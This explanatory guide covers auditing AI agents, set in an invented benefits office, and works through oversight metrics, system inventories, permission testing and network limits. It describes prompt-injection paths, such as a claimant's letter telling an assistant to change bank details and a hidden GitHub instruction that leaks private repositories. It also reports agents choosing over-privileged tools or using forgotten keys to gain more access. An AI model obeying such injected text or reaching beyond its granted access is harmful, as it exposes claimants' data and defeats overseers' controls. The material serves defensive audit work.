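The agencies' main demands are that each agent has its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and that the system checks those permissions again at every request. Agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their actions. The people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies specifically want approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and for network egress (traffic that leaves the system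 for other machines). They also want organisations to assign legal accountability, test their incident response plans and expand an agent's access in stages.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The benefits office would have trouble meeting this recommendation even before the auditor tested anything, because its assistant reads people's payslips and drafts decisions about their housing, which the EU classes as high-risk. The two texts use "risk" for somewhat different purposes, but this task would be hard to call low-risk in either sense. If the office has adopted the guidance, it must take the assistant off these claims or record who accepted the exception and why. Removing the five tools that change records or send messages would reduce the danger considerably, but the data would be just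 as sensitive.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is more open to such uses, provided that the organisation limits them. It is also voluntary. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. In the ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework has four dimensions:

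1. Assess and limit the risks beforehand, by choosing suitable uses and restricting an agent's autonomy, tools and data.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable, by defining the checkpoints at which a human must approve.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as baseline tests and a list of approved services that it may reach.
4. Enable users to act responsibly, through transparency and training.

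The second dimension is useful to the benefits office, whose approval rule covers only drafts. But the organisation still has to decide which checkpoints matter.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May. Version 1.5 draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies from Google, Tencent and others, according to the news service MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias among the new topics. An audit report that names the framework should therefore give the version.

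### What each text demands

The table shows the main demands on each part of the surrounding system. Only the first column is law.

| Component | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | *Careful adoption* | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training data of good quality; relevant and representative input data | Document how and why the organisation chose its data | Set quality requirements and record where data came from | Check inputs and consider how far to trust each source | Limit the data an agent can reach |
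| Access | Resist outsiders' attempts to alter the system | Evaluate security and resilience | Document tools and computing resources | Least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, a check at every request | Limit tools and allow only approved services |
| Records | Automatic logs, which deployers keep for at least six months | Monitor the system in use and document the results | Log events at least while the system is in use | Log tool use and decisions, and stop agents writing to the logs | Monitor agents after launch |
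| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Define, assess and document oversight | Set processes for responsible use | Designers or operators decide which actions need approval | Define checkpoints for human approval |
| Organisation | Monitor, report incidents and, for public bodies, assess effects on rights | Assign roles and keep an inventory of AI systems | Policy, risk assessment, internal audit and correction | Assign accountability and test incident plans | Keep people accountable and train users |

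The texts agree on most subjects and differ mainly in detail. *Careful adoption* is the most useful on access, which ISO/IEC 42001 covers only briefly. Of the five, only the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs. An auditor can take the access criteria from one text and the log period from another, as long as the report names the source of each criterion and states whether it binds the office.

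### Turning "effective" oversight into a criterion

An auditor can't measure a system against the word "effectively" in Article 14. If a regulator has published an interpretation, the auditor should start with that. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guide to this article, the *Human oversight guideline*. But a general guide can't contain the right number for one office's housing letters, so the office has to set it.

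The office can start with the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent, which here is a wrong decision reaching a claimant. In the invented figures used earlier, the assistant produces 118 wrong drafts a week. Suppose the office decides to tolerate at most 12 wrong letters a week, or just over 600 a year. Caseworkers must then stop 106 of the 118, so the *catch rate*, the share of faulty outputs that reviewers stop or correct, must be about 90%. The office's managers should set and sign off on that limit, because the auditor has no authority to decide how many people may receive a wrong decision.

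The next step is to decide which mistakes count as errors. A misspelled street name matters less than a wrong payment, so the office might count only mistakes that change an amount, a deadline or a right to appeal.

The office must also say how it will measure the catch rate. It could plant *seeded faults*, known errors that show whether reviewers notice them, among the ordinary drafts, and discard those drafts after review so that no claimant receives one. The complete criterion might read:

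Each quarter, the office plants 61 drafts with serious errors among caseworkers' normal work. The mix of errors matches the mix found in real drafts. Caseworkers must correct or reject at least 59 of the 61. They must be able to see the source documents and their dates, and to reject a draft without a manager's permission. The software must hold every letter until a caseworker approves it.

The test uses 61 planted errors and a pass mark of 59 so that caseworkers who catch only 90% of errors are unlikely to pass by luck. If each catch were independent of the others, they would miss two or fewer out of 61 less than 5% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is above 90%. But caseworkers who really catch 95% of errors would still fail about 59% of the time, so the office would need to plant more errors to tell 95% from 90% reliably.

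The mix of errors matters even more. Since 100 of the 118 real errors come from the old earnings limit, about 52 of the 61 planted drafts should contain this error. Caseworkers cannot spot it while their screens show the same old document, so they would miss all 52 and the office would fail badly. Telling them to read more carefully would not help, so the office would have to remove the old document or show its date prominently.

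Once the old document is gone, the assistant misapplies the rules in about 20 drafts a week. Caseworkers could then miss 12 of those 20, a catch rate of only 40%, and still stay within the limit on wrong letters. Few people would call that effective oversight, and at that rate caseworkers would miss most of the errors the next time an outdated document got into the index. The office therefore needs both a limit on wrong letters and a minimum catch rate.

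A court could still decide that "effective" legally requires more than 90%. But the office would at least have a requirement that it could fail to meet, and a written reason for the number.

### Should the texts set the thresholds themselves?

Critics can fairly complain that these texts name many controls but leave the reader to work out the specifics. Davis and colleagues find that the AI Act gives little guidance on where in a system an audit should take place, who should take part or which qualities to evaluate. *Careful adoption* recommends more than 100 practices but sets no numerical standard for any of them. Two offices could both claim to follow it even if one reviewed its agents' permissions every week and the other every three years.

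An organisation that sets its own threshold also has a reason to set it low. If the benefits office measured a catch rate of 70% and only then set the threshold at 65%, it would be certain to pass.

The argument against setting a single number in law is that it would suit very few uses. The benefits office needed a catch rate of 90% one month. The next month, after a change to its documents, it needed 40% to stay within its limit on wrong letters. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would need a different figure. A number in a law is also slow to change. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in the Omnibus. They dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after launch, partly so that providers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

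A requirement that sets a fixed number can be easy to check but offer little protection. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. An auditor can check that two people confirmed the match, but both may have made the same mistake if they were hurried and looking at the same blurred photograph.

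The reply is convincing about thresholds, and the AI Act already contains a sensible compromise. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. They can choose the numbers themselves, but must do so before testing. Article 26 has no such rule for human review, and deployers would benefit from one.

The reply is a much weaker excuse for the shortage of test procedures, because settings with different standards can share a procedure. A hospital and a benefits office, for example, could plant errors and count the misses in the same way, then apply different pass marks.

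They cannot partly because the methods are immature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that security evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording, and that they only partly reflect real use. IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents when MDDI launched Singapore's framework. Until better methods are available, auditors will have to design much of the test themselves, and they should publish the procedure with the result so that another auditor can repeat it.

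## How does an auditor establish what the system consists of?

An auditor maps the system before testing it, because they can test only the parts they know about. Suppose the benefits office requires approval for every tool that changes records, but its list of tools leaves one out. The office can then pass the audit while the missing tool changes records without approval.

### Setting the boundary and listing the parts

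The easiest way to set the boundary is to start from the harm and work backwards. A wrong benefits letter can come from anything that supplied, changed or approved its text, so all of that belongs inside the boundary, including the payroll feed. The city's payment system is harder to place, because the assistant can change the records that system uses but not how it calculates. The auditor could exclude the calculations if the audit report says so and names whoever checks them.

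How finely to divide the system depends partly on access. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content moderation service, which looks like one component from outside, while people inside can see a model, filters, review queues and customisation layers. The auditor should mark every part they could not look inside.

Each part then needs a named owner who can change it or switch it off. For each data flow, the auditor notes what moves, in which direction, under which credential, and whether anything keeps a copy. Finally, the auditor records the model version, the system prompt, the temperature, the date of the document index, and the tools with their permissions. These should all be captured on the same day, because a prompt from March and a tool list from June may never have been in use together.

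Software companies publish a *bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product, and newer versions include AI models and datasets. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored three existing formats on 16 kinds of information relevant to agents. They covered between 1 and 2 of the 16, while its own format covered 14. Its own high score is to be expected because the paper also chose the categories, but the gaps in the existing formats matter to an auditor because they include tool permissions, what credentials give access to, and approval steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an entry for a server that provides tools, listing its name, version, permissions, digital signature, last audit date and a hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes). No standards body has ratified such a format, but a spreadsheet with those columns would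 be enough for an office with 12 tools.

### Looking for tools that nobody declared

All of this produces a declared inventory, which contains what people remembered and chose to mention. The auditor then compares it with records kept for other reasons, such as network logs, invoices, expense claims, lists of accounts and keys, and cloud providers' usage records. *AI Trust OS* (2026) demonstrates this with a program that read one organisation's cloud records and found four active models. One of them, a custom classifier in production, was missing from the official register and had no accountable owner.

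Tools on employees' own computers are harder to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains what each kind of record misses. A network log shows a connection to an AI supplier but not which program opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same. The log may also miss laptops outside the office, and a model that runs on the laptop itself creates no outside traffic. A software inventory lists installed products, but a working agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that nobody installed. Free tools don't appear on invoices, yet they are widely used. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that the paper cites, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer.

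Suspicious behaviour isn't enough to identify agents either, because ordinary automation scripts also contact outside services and run commands. Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows computer with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, over five runs. Some of the ordinary workloads were "behavioural twins", which acted exactly like an agent but connected to a service without AI. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

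In that small test, run by the detector's own designers, the detector still detected an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. Repeated scans would help. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, eight scans would all miss it about 4% of the time. But all eight could miss an agent that runs only at the end of the month.

An auditor can also use two incomplete lists to make a rough estimate of how many tools are missing from both. Suppose the benefits office declares 18 AI tools and the network logs show 12, nine of which were declared. The logs therefore include half of the declared tools. If they also include half of the undeclared ones, the three they show imply that about six exist, so about three are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a tool used on a personal laptop is likely to be missing from both.

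### How complete are real inventories?

Public cases show serious omissions, but none gives a reliable omission rate. California's state agencies must report their high-risk automated decision systems every year. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) lists six in use, one in development and one discontinued trial. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) says the state had reported none a year earlier. Some of the six, including COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had been in use for years. LAist reported that the state's employment department had also used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

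These systems could be found without a network scan. The corrections department had already said that it used software to predict behaviour after release, yet the state's total was still zero. The problem seems to have been the definition of "high-risk". In the latest round, six more agencies reported systems and then withdrew them after deciding that the systems fell outside the legal definition. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every AI system before classifying any, and record each excluded system with the reason for excluding it.

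In 2025, researchers for the state legislature told lawmakers about continuity gaps in Virginia's AI register (Virginia Mercury, *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows*, 2025). A state report a year later found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks (Mirshahi, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, 2026).

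The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the inventory gives little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform, and even an inventory with every field filled in can leave out a system.

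Surveys suggest that the gaps in private organisations are large. In the survey of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, though this figure counts people rather than systems. Canale and Soulis also quote a vendor's estimate that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI. That estimate deserves more caution because security vendors profit from concern about unseen AI.

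### From a list to a graph

The auditor draws a *directed graph* to show how one part of the system can affect another, which a list of parts does not show. Each data store, model, tool, account and person is a node, and an arrow shows where information or an action can go next. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that draws such graphs from an agent's source code. In a sample of 100 projects, the software listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links, while one existing bill-of-materials tool listed 3,615 entries and no links between them.

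The most useful thing to look for is a path from an untrusted input to a consequential action. The invented benefits office might have this one:

claimant's uploaded letter → claim file → search → model → tool that changes bank details → payment record

The claimant writes the incoming letter, so the office does not control its text. If the letter contains an instruction to replace the bank details on file, the model might follow it. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. The caseworker approves the outgoing letters that the model drafts, but changes to the payment record do not require her approval. An auditor should test the path from the claimant's letter to the payment record first.

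If caseworkers share the model's notes, the model could also copy the sentence into them and act on it a week later, when another caseworker's request brings the note back. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates a similar route. An instruction hidden in a report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, came back to an agent through its stored conversation history. The agent had permission to read that history and to send Slack messages, so the instruction could make it send retrieved information to someone the user had never authorised.

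Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 public agent programs and found that 238 of them (4.4%) had a path from a prompt to a sensitive tool, most often one that sends something outside the system. They checked 100 of the reported paths by hand and confirmed 73. Twenty-five of the other 27 were real paths to tools that could do little damage, such as a read-only database query. They also checked 100 agents with powerful tools that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found nine risks it had missed. The 4.4% does not measure the share of working systems that an attacker could exploit, because the programs came from public code collections and the graph shows only which paths the code permits, not whether the model would take them. An auditor can use the graph to choose which paths to test, but needs the tests to find out whether the model takes them and whether an attacker could exploit them.

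### Harmless permissions that combine

Auditors usually review permissions one at a time, which can miss dangerous combinations. In an example from *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent that may read a confidential document and may send messages outside can leak the document without violating either permission. The two permissions can also belong to different agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that individually safe agents become unsafe together exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a forbidden combination. An auditor can therefore list the forbidden combinations and check the pooled permissions of all the agents against them.

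Pooling everything will raise many false alarms, because two agents with no connection can't combine anything. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) narrows the search to agents that can influence each other. Agent A can influence agent B if A can write to something B reads, such as a shared queue, or if the two can exchange messages directly.

Parisel also measures how much of the organisation a pair of permissions spans. For two different resources, the span is *m* × 2^−(2*D* + 1), where *m* is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2, and *D* is the depth in the organisation's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. In Parisel's invented company, two sensitive resources in different teams of the finance division have a span of 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.05. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, the span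 is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The graph includes an arrow between two agents only if the widest relevant span reaches a threshold set by the company, which is 0.22 in this example.

One agent in the example writes evidence to a review queue and can open a restricted item only after approval. A second agent reads that queue and writes the approval. Their permissions span 0.05 and 0.22 respectively, well below the company's limit of 0.5 for one agent. But the first agent supplies the evidence used to decide its own request, so it can influence the approval that is supposed to restrain it.

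The benefits office could create the same problem. Suppose the city adds a payments agent that releases money when the case notes support it. The assistant cannot release money, and the payments agent never reads claimants' letters. But one of the assistant's tools writes case notes, so a sentence in a claimant's letter could reach the payment decision through those notes. An auditor who reviewed each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

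Parisel's threshold could hide this link, because resources within one department have a small span. A small office should set the threshold at zero and draw every connection. The method also ignores the order of events and gives reading and deleting the same record a span of zero. It is a theory with a constructed example and no field data. Parisel treats a warning as a reason to review a configuration, and a warning can support little more than that.

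### Parts that belong to a supplier

The benefits office sends text to its model supplier and gets text back. In between, the supplier may apply filters, add instructions or use another company's servers. Neumann and Singh point out that typically no organisation in such a chain can see all of it. An auditor can download and inspect an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, but may still be unable to inspect the services around it.

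A supplier can also replace the model without changing the product name. If the new version writes shorter explanations of appeal rights, the letters will change with no entry in the office's change log. Where possible, the office should ask for a fixed, dated version and a contract that requires advance notice of changes. It can also run the same 20 old claims every week. If the results shift by more than their usual variation and nobody in the office has changed anything, a change by the supplier is the likely cause.

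A company can also lose its access to the model. Anthropic suspended Belo's accounts on a Friday in April 2026. Davis and colleagues describe them as downstream accounts, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that about 60 employees could not work because their routines depended on Claude's integrations, skills and conversation histories. Anthropic cited policy violations without specifying which terms Belo had broken, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation*. Belo regained access after 15 hours, and the only explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive.

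The auditor should therefore map the supplier account as a separate node, along with everything that stops working when it closes. For the benefits office, 15 hours without the account could mean losing a full working day and about 200 drafts. The auditor should ask whether caseworkers can still decide claims by hand and whether the office holds its own copy of the assistant's notes. A second supplier would help, but the same prompt with a different model is a different system, so the office would have to test it before an emergency.

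### When to reopen the audit

Parisel's procedure requires a new graph whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. A new model should also trigger a new graph, even though the arrows may stay the same.

| Change | What to do again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run the full test set through the complete system |
| New tool, credential or approved internet address | Redraw the graph and test each new path to a consequential action |
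| New source of documents or notes | Find out who can write to it, then follow the arrows from there |
| Approval step moved or removed | Test every path that relied on it |
| New group of users or type of claim | Reconsider the boundary and the audit criteria |
| Edited page in the document index | Test the claims that depend on that page |

Some changes never reach a change log. Neumann and Singh warn that agents may find and choose services while they run, so the map has to show everything an agent can reach, including services it has never used, which do not appear in records of past runs. Canale and Soulis add that agents leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved.

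Official statements go out of date in the same way. According to APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission*, in February 2026 an Australian disability services regulator replaced a statement that it used no AI with one disclosing an office chatbot and a contact centre that used AI to transcribe calls and analyse customers' mood. The tracker, which uses an AI model to compare versions of such statements, shows when the statement changed but not when the regulator began using the tools. An auditor would need invoices and account records to find that out.

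## How are permissions and network access tested?

A map of the system shows which records, tools and outside addresses an agent might be able to reach. An auditor has to test which of them it can actually reach, and asking the model to misbehave isn't enough. Suppose the auditor tells the invented benefits assistant to open a city councillor's housing file, and the model refuses. That shows how the model responded once, but not whether anything would have stopped it if it had agreed. The auditor should also use the assistant's credential to send the same request to the case database without going through the model. Ordinary software normally applies an access rule the same way every time, so a couple of attempts can show whether the database blocks the request, even when hundreds of refusals from the model would not.

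### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can use its own account, a person's account, or a *delegated token*, which is a credential that lets it do certain things on behalf of a named person.

If the agent has its own account, its actions are easy to find in a log, but if all 40 caseworkers share that account, each request can reach everyone's files. Using a caseworker's account instead limits the agent to the files that person can open, although that person's permissions usually still go well beyond the task. The log will also record the agent's actions as the caseworker's, including changes to a claimant's bank details.

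NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes how people commonly give agents their passwords, or run agents on their laptops under their own user accounts. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A delegated token can do this. When a caseworker opens the housing claim, the city's login service could issue a token that names both her and the assistant, covers only that claim and expires after an hour. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one program act for a user without knowing the user's password, already supports much of this.

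Expiry matters because many keys work for anyone who holds them. NIST points out that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find a forgotten one and use it to gain more access. The auditor should search everything the agent can read for working keys, and try an expired token to see whether the database still accepts it.

Guidance on agent identity is recent, and none of it is binding. In its February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing standards might need to change. The August post draws on the replies. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, sets out principles for such systems. *Agentic Identity and Access Management*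 (2026), industry guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a unique, short-lived identity for each agent. The benefits office could easily turn that into a criterion requiring every change in the case database to carry the names of both the assistant and the caseworker it acted for, and every token to expire within an hour.

### When a program may do more than its user

Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into misusing authority that they lack themselves. Norm Hardy's 1988 example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. It had permission to write to the folder that held the company's billing records. A user without that permission told it to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler could not detect that it was using its own permission to carry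 out the user's request.

A language model is especially prone to the confused deputy problem because it takes instructions as ordinary text and also reads text written by strangers. Suppose the benefits assistant uses one shared account, and a claimant writes a letter asking it to include the notes from a neighbour's claim in the reply. The shared account can open the neighbour's file, even though the claimant can't and the caseworker may not be able to.

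*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a failure of this kind, in which untrusted instructions are carried out with the user's authority. This view is useful because it points to a repair that doesn't depend on the model spotting the trick. If the database checks whether the caseworker who started the task may open the neighbour's file, it can refuse the request even when the model obeys the letter. But if the same caseworker handles both claims, her rights cover both files, and only a token restricted to the open claim would stop the leak.

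The auditor can create two caseworker accounts, only one of which has access to a made-up file, and ask the assistant for the file from each. If both requests succeed, the assistant is probably using its own permissions instead of each caseworker's. The auditor should then repeat the request from the account that has access while a different claim is open.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let somebody contest it afterwards. A delegated token helps with tracing and limiting actions, but a claimant who wants to contest a decision also needs an office that will respond to the challenge.

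### Five places to limit access

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far ordinary practice can be from this rule, using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user signs in with an older type of access token that covers all their repositories (project folders), the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository alone.

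In a reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that allowed only read access to that public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. People choose tokens with broad access to avoid changing the settings each time.

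An organisation can limit an agent's access at five levels, but a limit at one level may leave access at the next unrestricted. The examples are invented.

| Level | Limit in the benefits office | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model sees only the tools for the current kind of task | Compare the tool list sent to the model with the approved list |
| Each call | The software checks permission at every call, not just when the session starts | Withdraw a permission halfway through a task, then repeat the call |
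| Arguments | The address tool accepts only the number of the claim that is open | Send the tool another claim number |
| Data returned | A query about earnings returns the payslip figures but not the claimant's health details | Compare the fields returned with the fields the task needs |
| Delegation | A helper agent that checks the sums gets no tool that writes | Use the helper's credential to try to change a test record |

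Hiding a tool from the model is the weakest of these limits when used on its own. This removes the tool from the model's list, but the credential may still work for any program that calls the tool directly. The auditor therefore needs to know where permissions are checked. If the assistant's own software does the checking, another program may bypass it by connecting directly to the tool. A check in the case database applies whether the request comes through the assistant or from another program.

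Testing which arguments a tool accepts often reveals more than reviewing the permission list. Permission to correct addresses covers every claimant in the city if the tool accepts any claim number, and a tool named "correct address" may also accept a bank account field.

Even with all five limits in place, the assistant can still open too many records. Suppose a caseworker handles 300 claims, and the assistant may open any of them for her. A run that opens all 300 in one evening passes every individual check. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. The benefits office could at least set a crude limit. A normal draft needs about 20 retrievals, so the software could stop any request after 60 retrievals and alert someone. The auditor can test this limit with made-up claims.

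### How much of the grant does the agent use?

Auditors can use logs to measure excess access. Suppose the benefits assistant used seven of its 12 tools in the past 90 days. Then 5/12, or 42%, of its granted access went unused.

That number gives every tool the same weight, however dangerous it is. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest counting a read permission as 1, a write permission as 3 and an administrative permission as 9. The assistant has seven tools that read and five that write or send, so the whole grant scores (7 × 1) + (5 × 3) = 22. If two readers and three writers are unused, they score (2 × 1) + (3 × 3) = 11, which is half of the weighted grant. The weights are a judgment, not a measurement of harm, but they stop an office from improving its score by removing only harmless tools.

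The office may still need a tool that it hasn't used. One of the five tools might recover overpayments at the end of the financial year, nine months away. Another might freeze payments in rare cases of suspected fraud. A third might belong to a caseworker on parental leave. For each unused tool, the auditor should ask who would need it, when, and how quickly the office could switch it back on. The year-end tool can stay off until the year ends if switching it on takes only ten minutes. The fraud tool probably has to stay on, with tight limits on its arguments.

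The opposite mistake is to treat a tool as justified because the agent used it. If the assistant uses a general record editor only to correct addresses, the log shows the editor as active even though most of its functions go unused. A 90-day log also doesn't show whether a successful call was necessary.

Excess access was common long before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a count of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. These figures depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides permissions. Still, an auditor who finds 42% of permissions unused shouldn't assume that the benefits office is unusually careless.

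### Fitting permissions to the task

An organisation usually assigns permissions by role, such as caseworker or accountant, because no administrator could work out what each person needs for every task. An agent receives many of its tasks as text, so software can read each task and grant only the permissions it seems to require.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this idea on 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the fewest permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict these labels and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared the model with an agent that permanently held all 15 permissions, giving riskier permissions more weight.

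Limits by department removed 27.9% of that weighted exposure. When the small model then cut the permissions to fit each task, the total removed rose to 84.4%. This increase is a good reason to consider the task as well as the role. But the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tried in its place with only six examples, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use, which required fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a necessary permission and an average precision of at least 0.90 (roughly, at least nine in ten grants had to be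 correct). None of the 12 combinations of model and settings met it.

With only 100 test tasks, the true rate behind the 21% could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. The tasks were also worded more clearly than real ones. A caseworker may type "sort this one out", which contains little information for the classifier to use. An attacker who can influence the task description can also cause the classifier to grant more permissions, so the role limits have to stay in place underneath. Noyan tested an additional layer that banned risky combinations of permissions, and it added no measurable benefit while the classifier was working. When the classifier was not working, the bans reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

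A security report can easily leave out the problems caused by *false denials*, which block access that a task needs. If the benefits office had the small model's rate, about 210 of its 1,000 weekly drafts would stop for lack of a permission. At two minutes each to sort out, that is seven hours of staff time a week, which is manageable across 40 caseworkers. The greater risk is that people get tired of the interruptions and ask for a broad token, or approve every request. One vendor that Parkinson and colleagues cite found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it gives little reason to rely on prompts as the main limit.

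An auditor should test the assistant with both forbidden tasks, to see which get through, and ordinary tasks, to see which the rules wrongly block. If the report covered only the forbidden tasks, an office could improve its result by switching the assistant off.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege* to reduce the friction. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, which draws on a budget that slowly refills. Powerful permissions use more of the budget. The amount also rises as the agent gets closer to combining three things: input from people the organisation doesn't trust, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send it outside. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of these three that the session already has, so it is 1.5 with one and 3 with two. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but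 the system refuses the request before calculating the amount.

A session keeps its count after the agent gives up a permission, because the text the agent read remains in the model's input. Ordinary permission systems lack this sensible feature. For example, if the assistant reads a payslip and then loses access to payslips, the salary is still in its input.

The proposal has no test results yet, but the rule about the three properties is useful even without the budget. The benefits assistant breaks this rule because it can read a claimant's letter, see payslips and change a record in one session. The office could split the work between two sessions. The first would read the letter and write the draft, without any tool that changes or sends anything. A caseworker would then enter the new address on a short form, and the second session would update the record from the form alone. The second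 session would have to run without the assistant's stored notes, since they could contain text from the letter.

### Telling the model which tools are powerful

Limits still leave the model some choice among the tools it may use. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label on each tool would improve that choice. They used ToolPrivBench, an existing set of 544 scenarios with six tools each. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three standard tools do this through the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications. Three risky tools also work, for example by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error and the second succeeds, so the agent never needs a risky tool.

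The researchers ran eight models under five conditions. In the first four, the models got no extra help, an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, a label giving each tool's type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, or both the instruction and the labels. In the fifth, the labels gave each tool's usual response time, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

Privilege labels reduced how often agents turned to a risky tool before trying all the standard ones, by up to 19.3 percentage points, which was half of the original rate. Labels about response time didn't help. But on most models, privilege labels alone mainly delayed the agent's turn to a risky tool until every standard one had failed. Combining the labels with the instruction worked better. The share of scenarios that agents completed without any risky tool rose on seven of the eight models, in the best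 case from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Even in the best case, the agent used a risky tool or failed to finish the task in almost half of the scenarios. The benchmark makes every standard tool fail once, which is harsher than normal use, and the tools were simulated. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may choose better. Parkinson and colleagues describe labels as an easy addition to enforced limits, not a replacement for them, which fits their results. The labels also have to come from someone the organisation trusts, since the maker of a malicious tool could label it harmless.

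The auditor can apply the benchmark's method in a test copy of the benefits system by making the address tool return a temporary error and checking whether the assistant tries again or switches to the general record editor. Because the model may respond differently each time, the auditor should repeat the test perhaps 50 times and report how often the assistant switches. If it switches often, removing its access to the editor is a better remedy than rewording the prompt.

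### What can leave through the network

Permissions limit what an agent can do inside the organisation's systems, and *egress* rules limit where data can go from there. Egress rules still help when someone has set the permissions incorrectly.

A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment in which an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer. Sandboxes vary widely in what they block. One that blocks access to the computer's files may still allow internet access, so an auditor learns very little from knowing only that an agent runs in a sandbox.

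A list of allowed addresses blocks every destination that isn't on it. The rule has to be enforced in the network equipment or in software that the agent can't change. An instruction in the system prompt isn't enough, because it doesn't restrict the programs that the agent runs.

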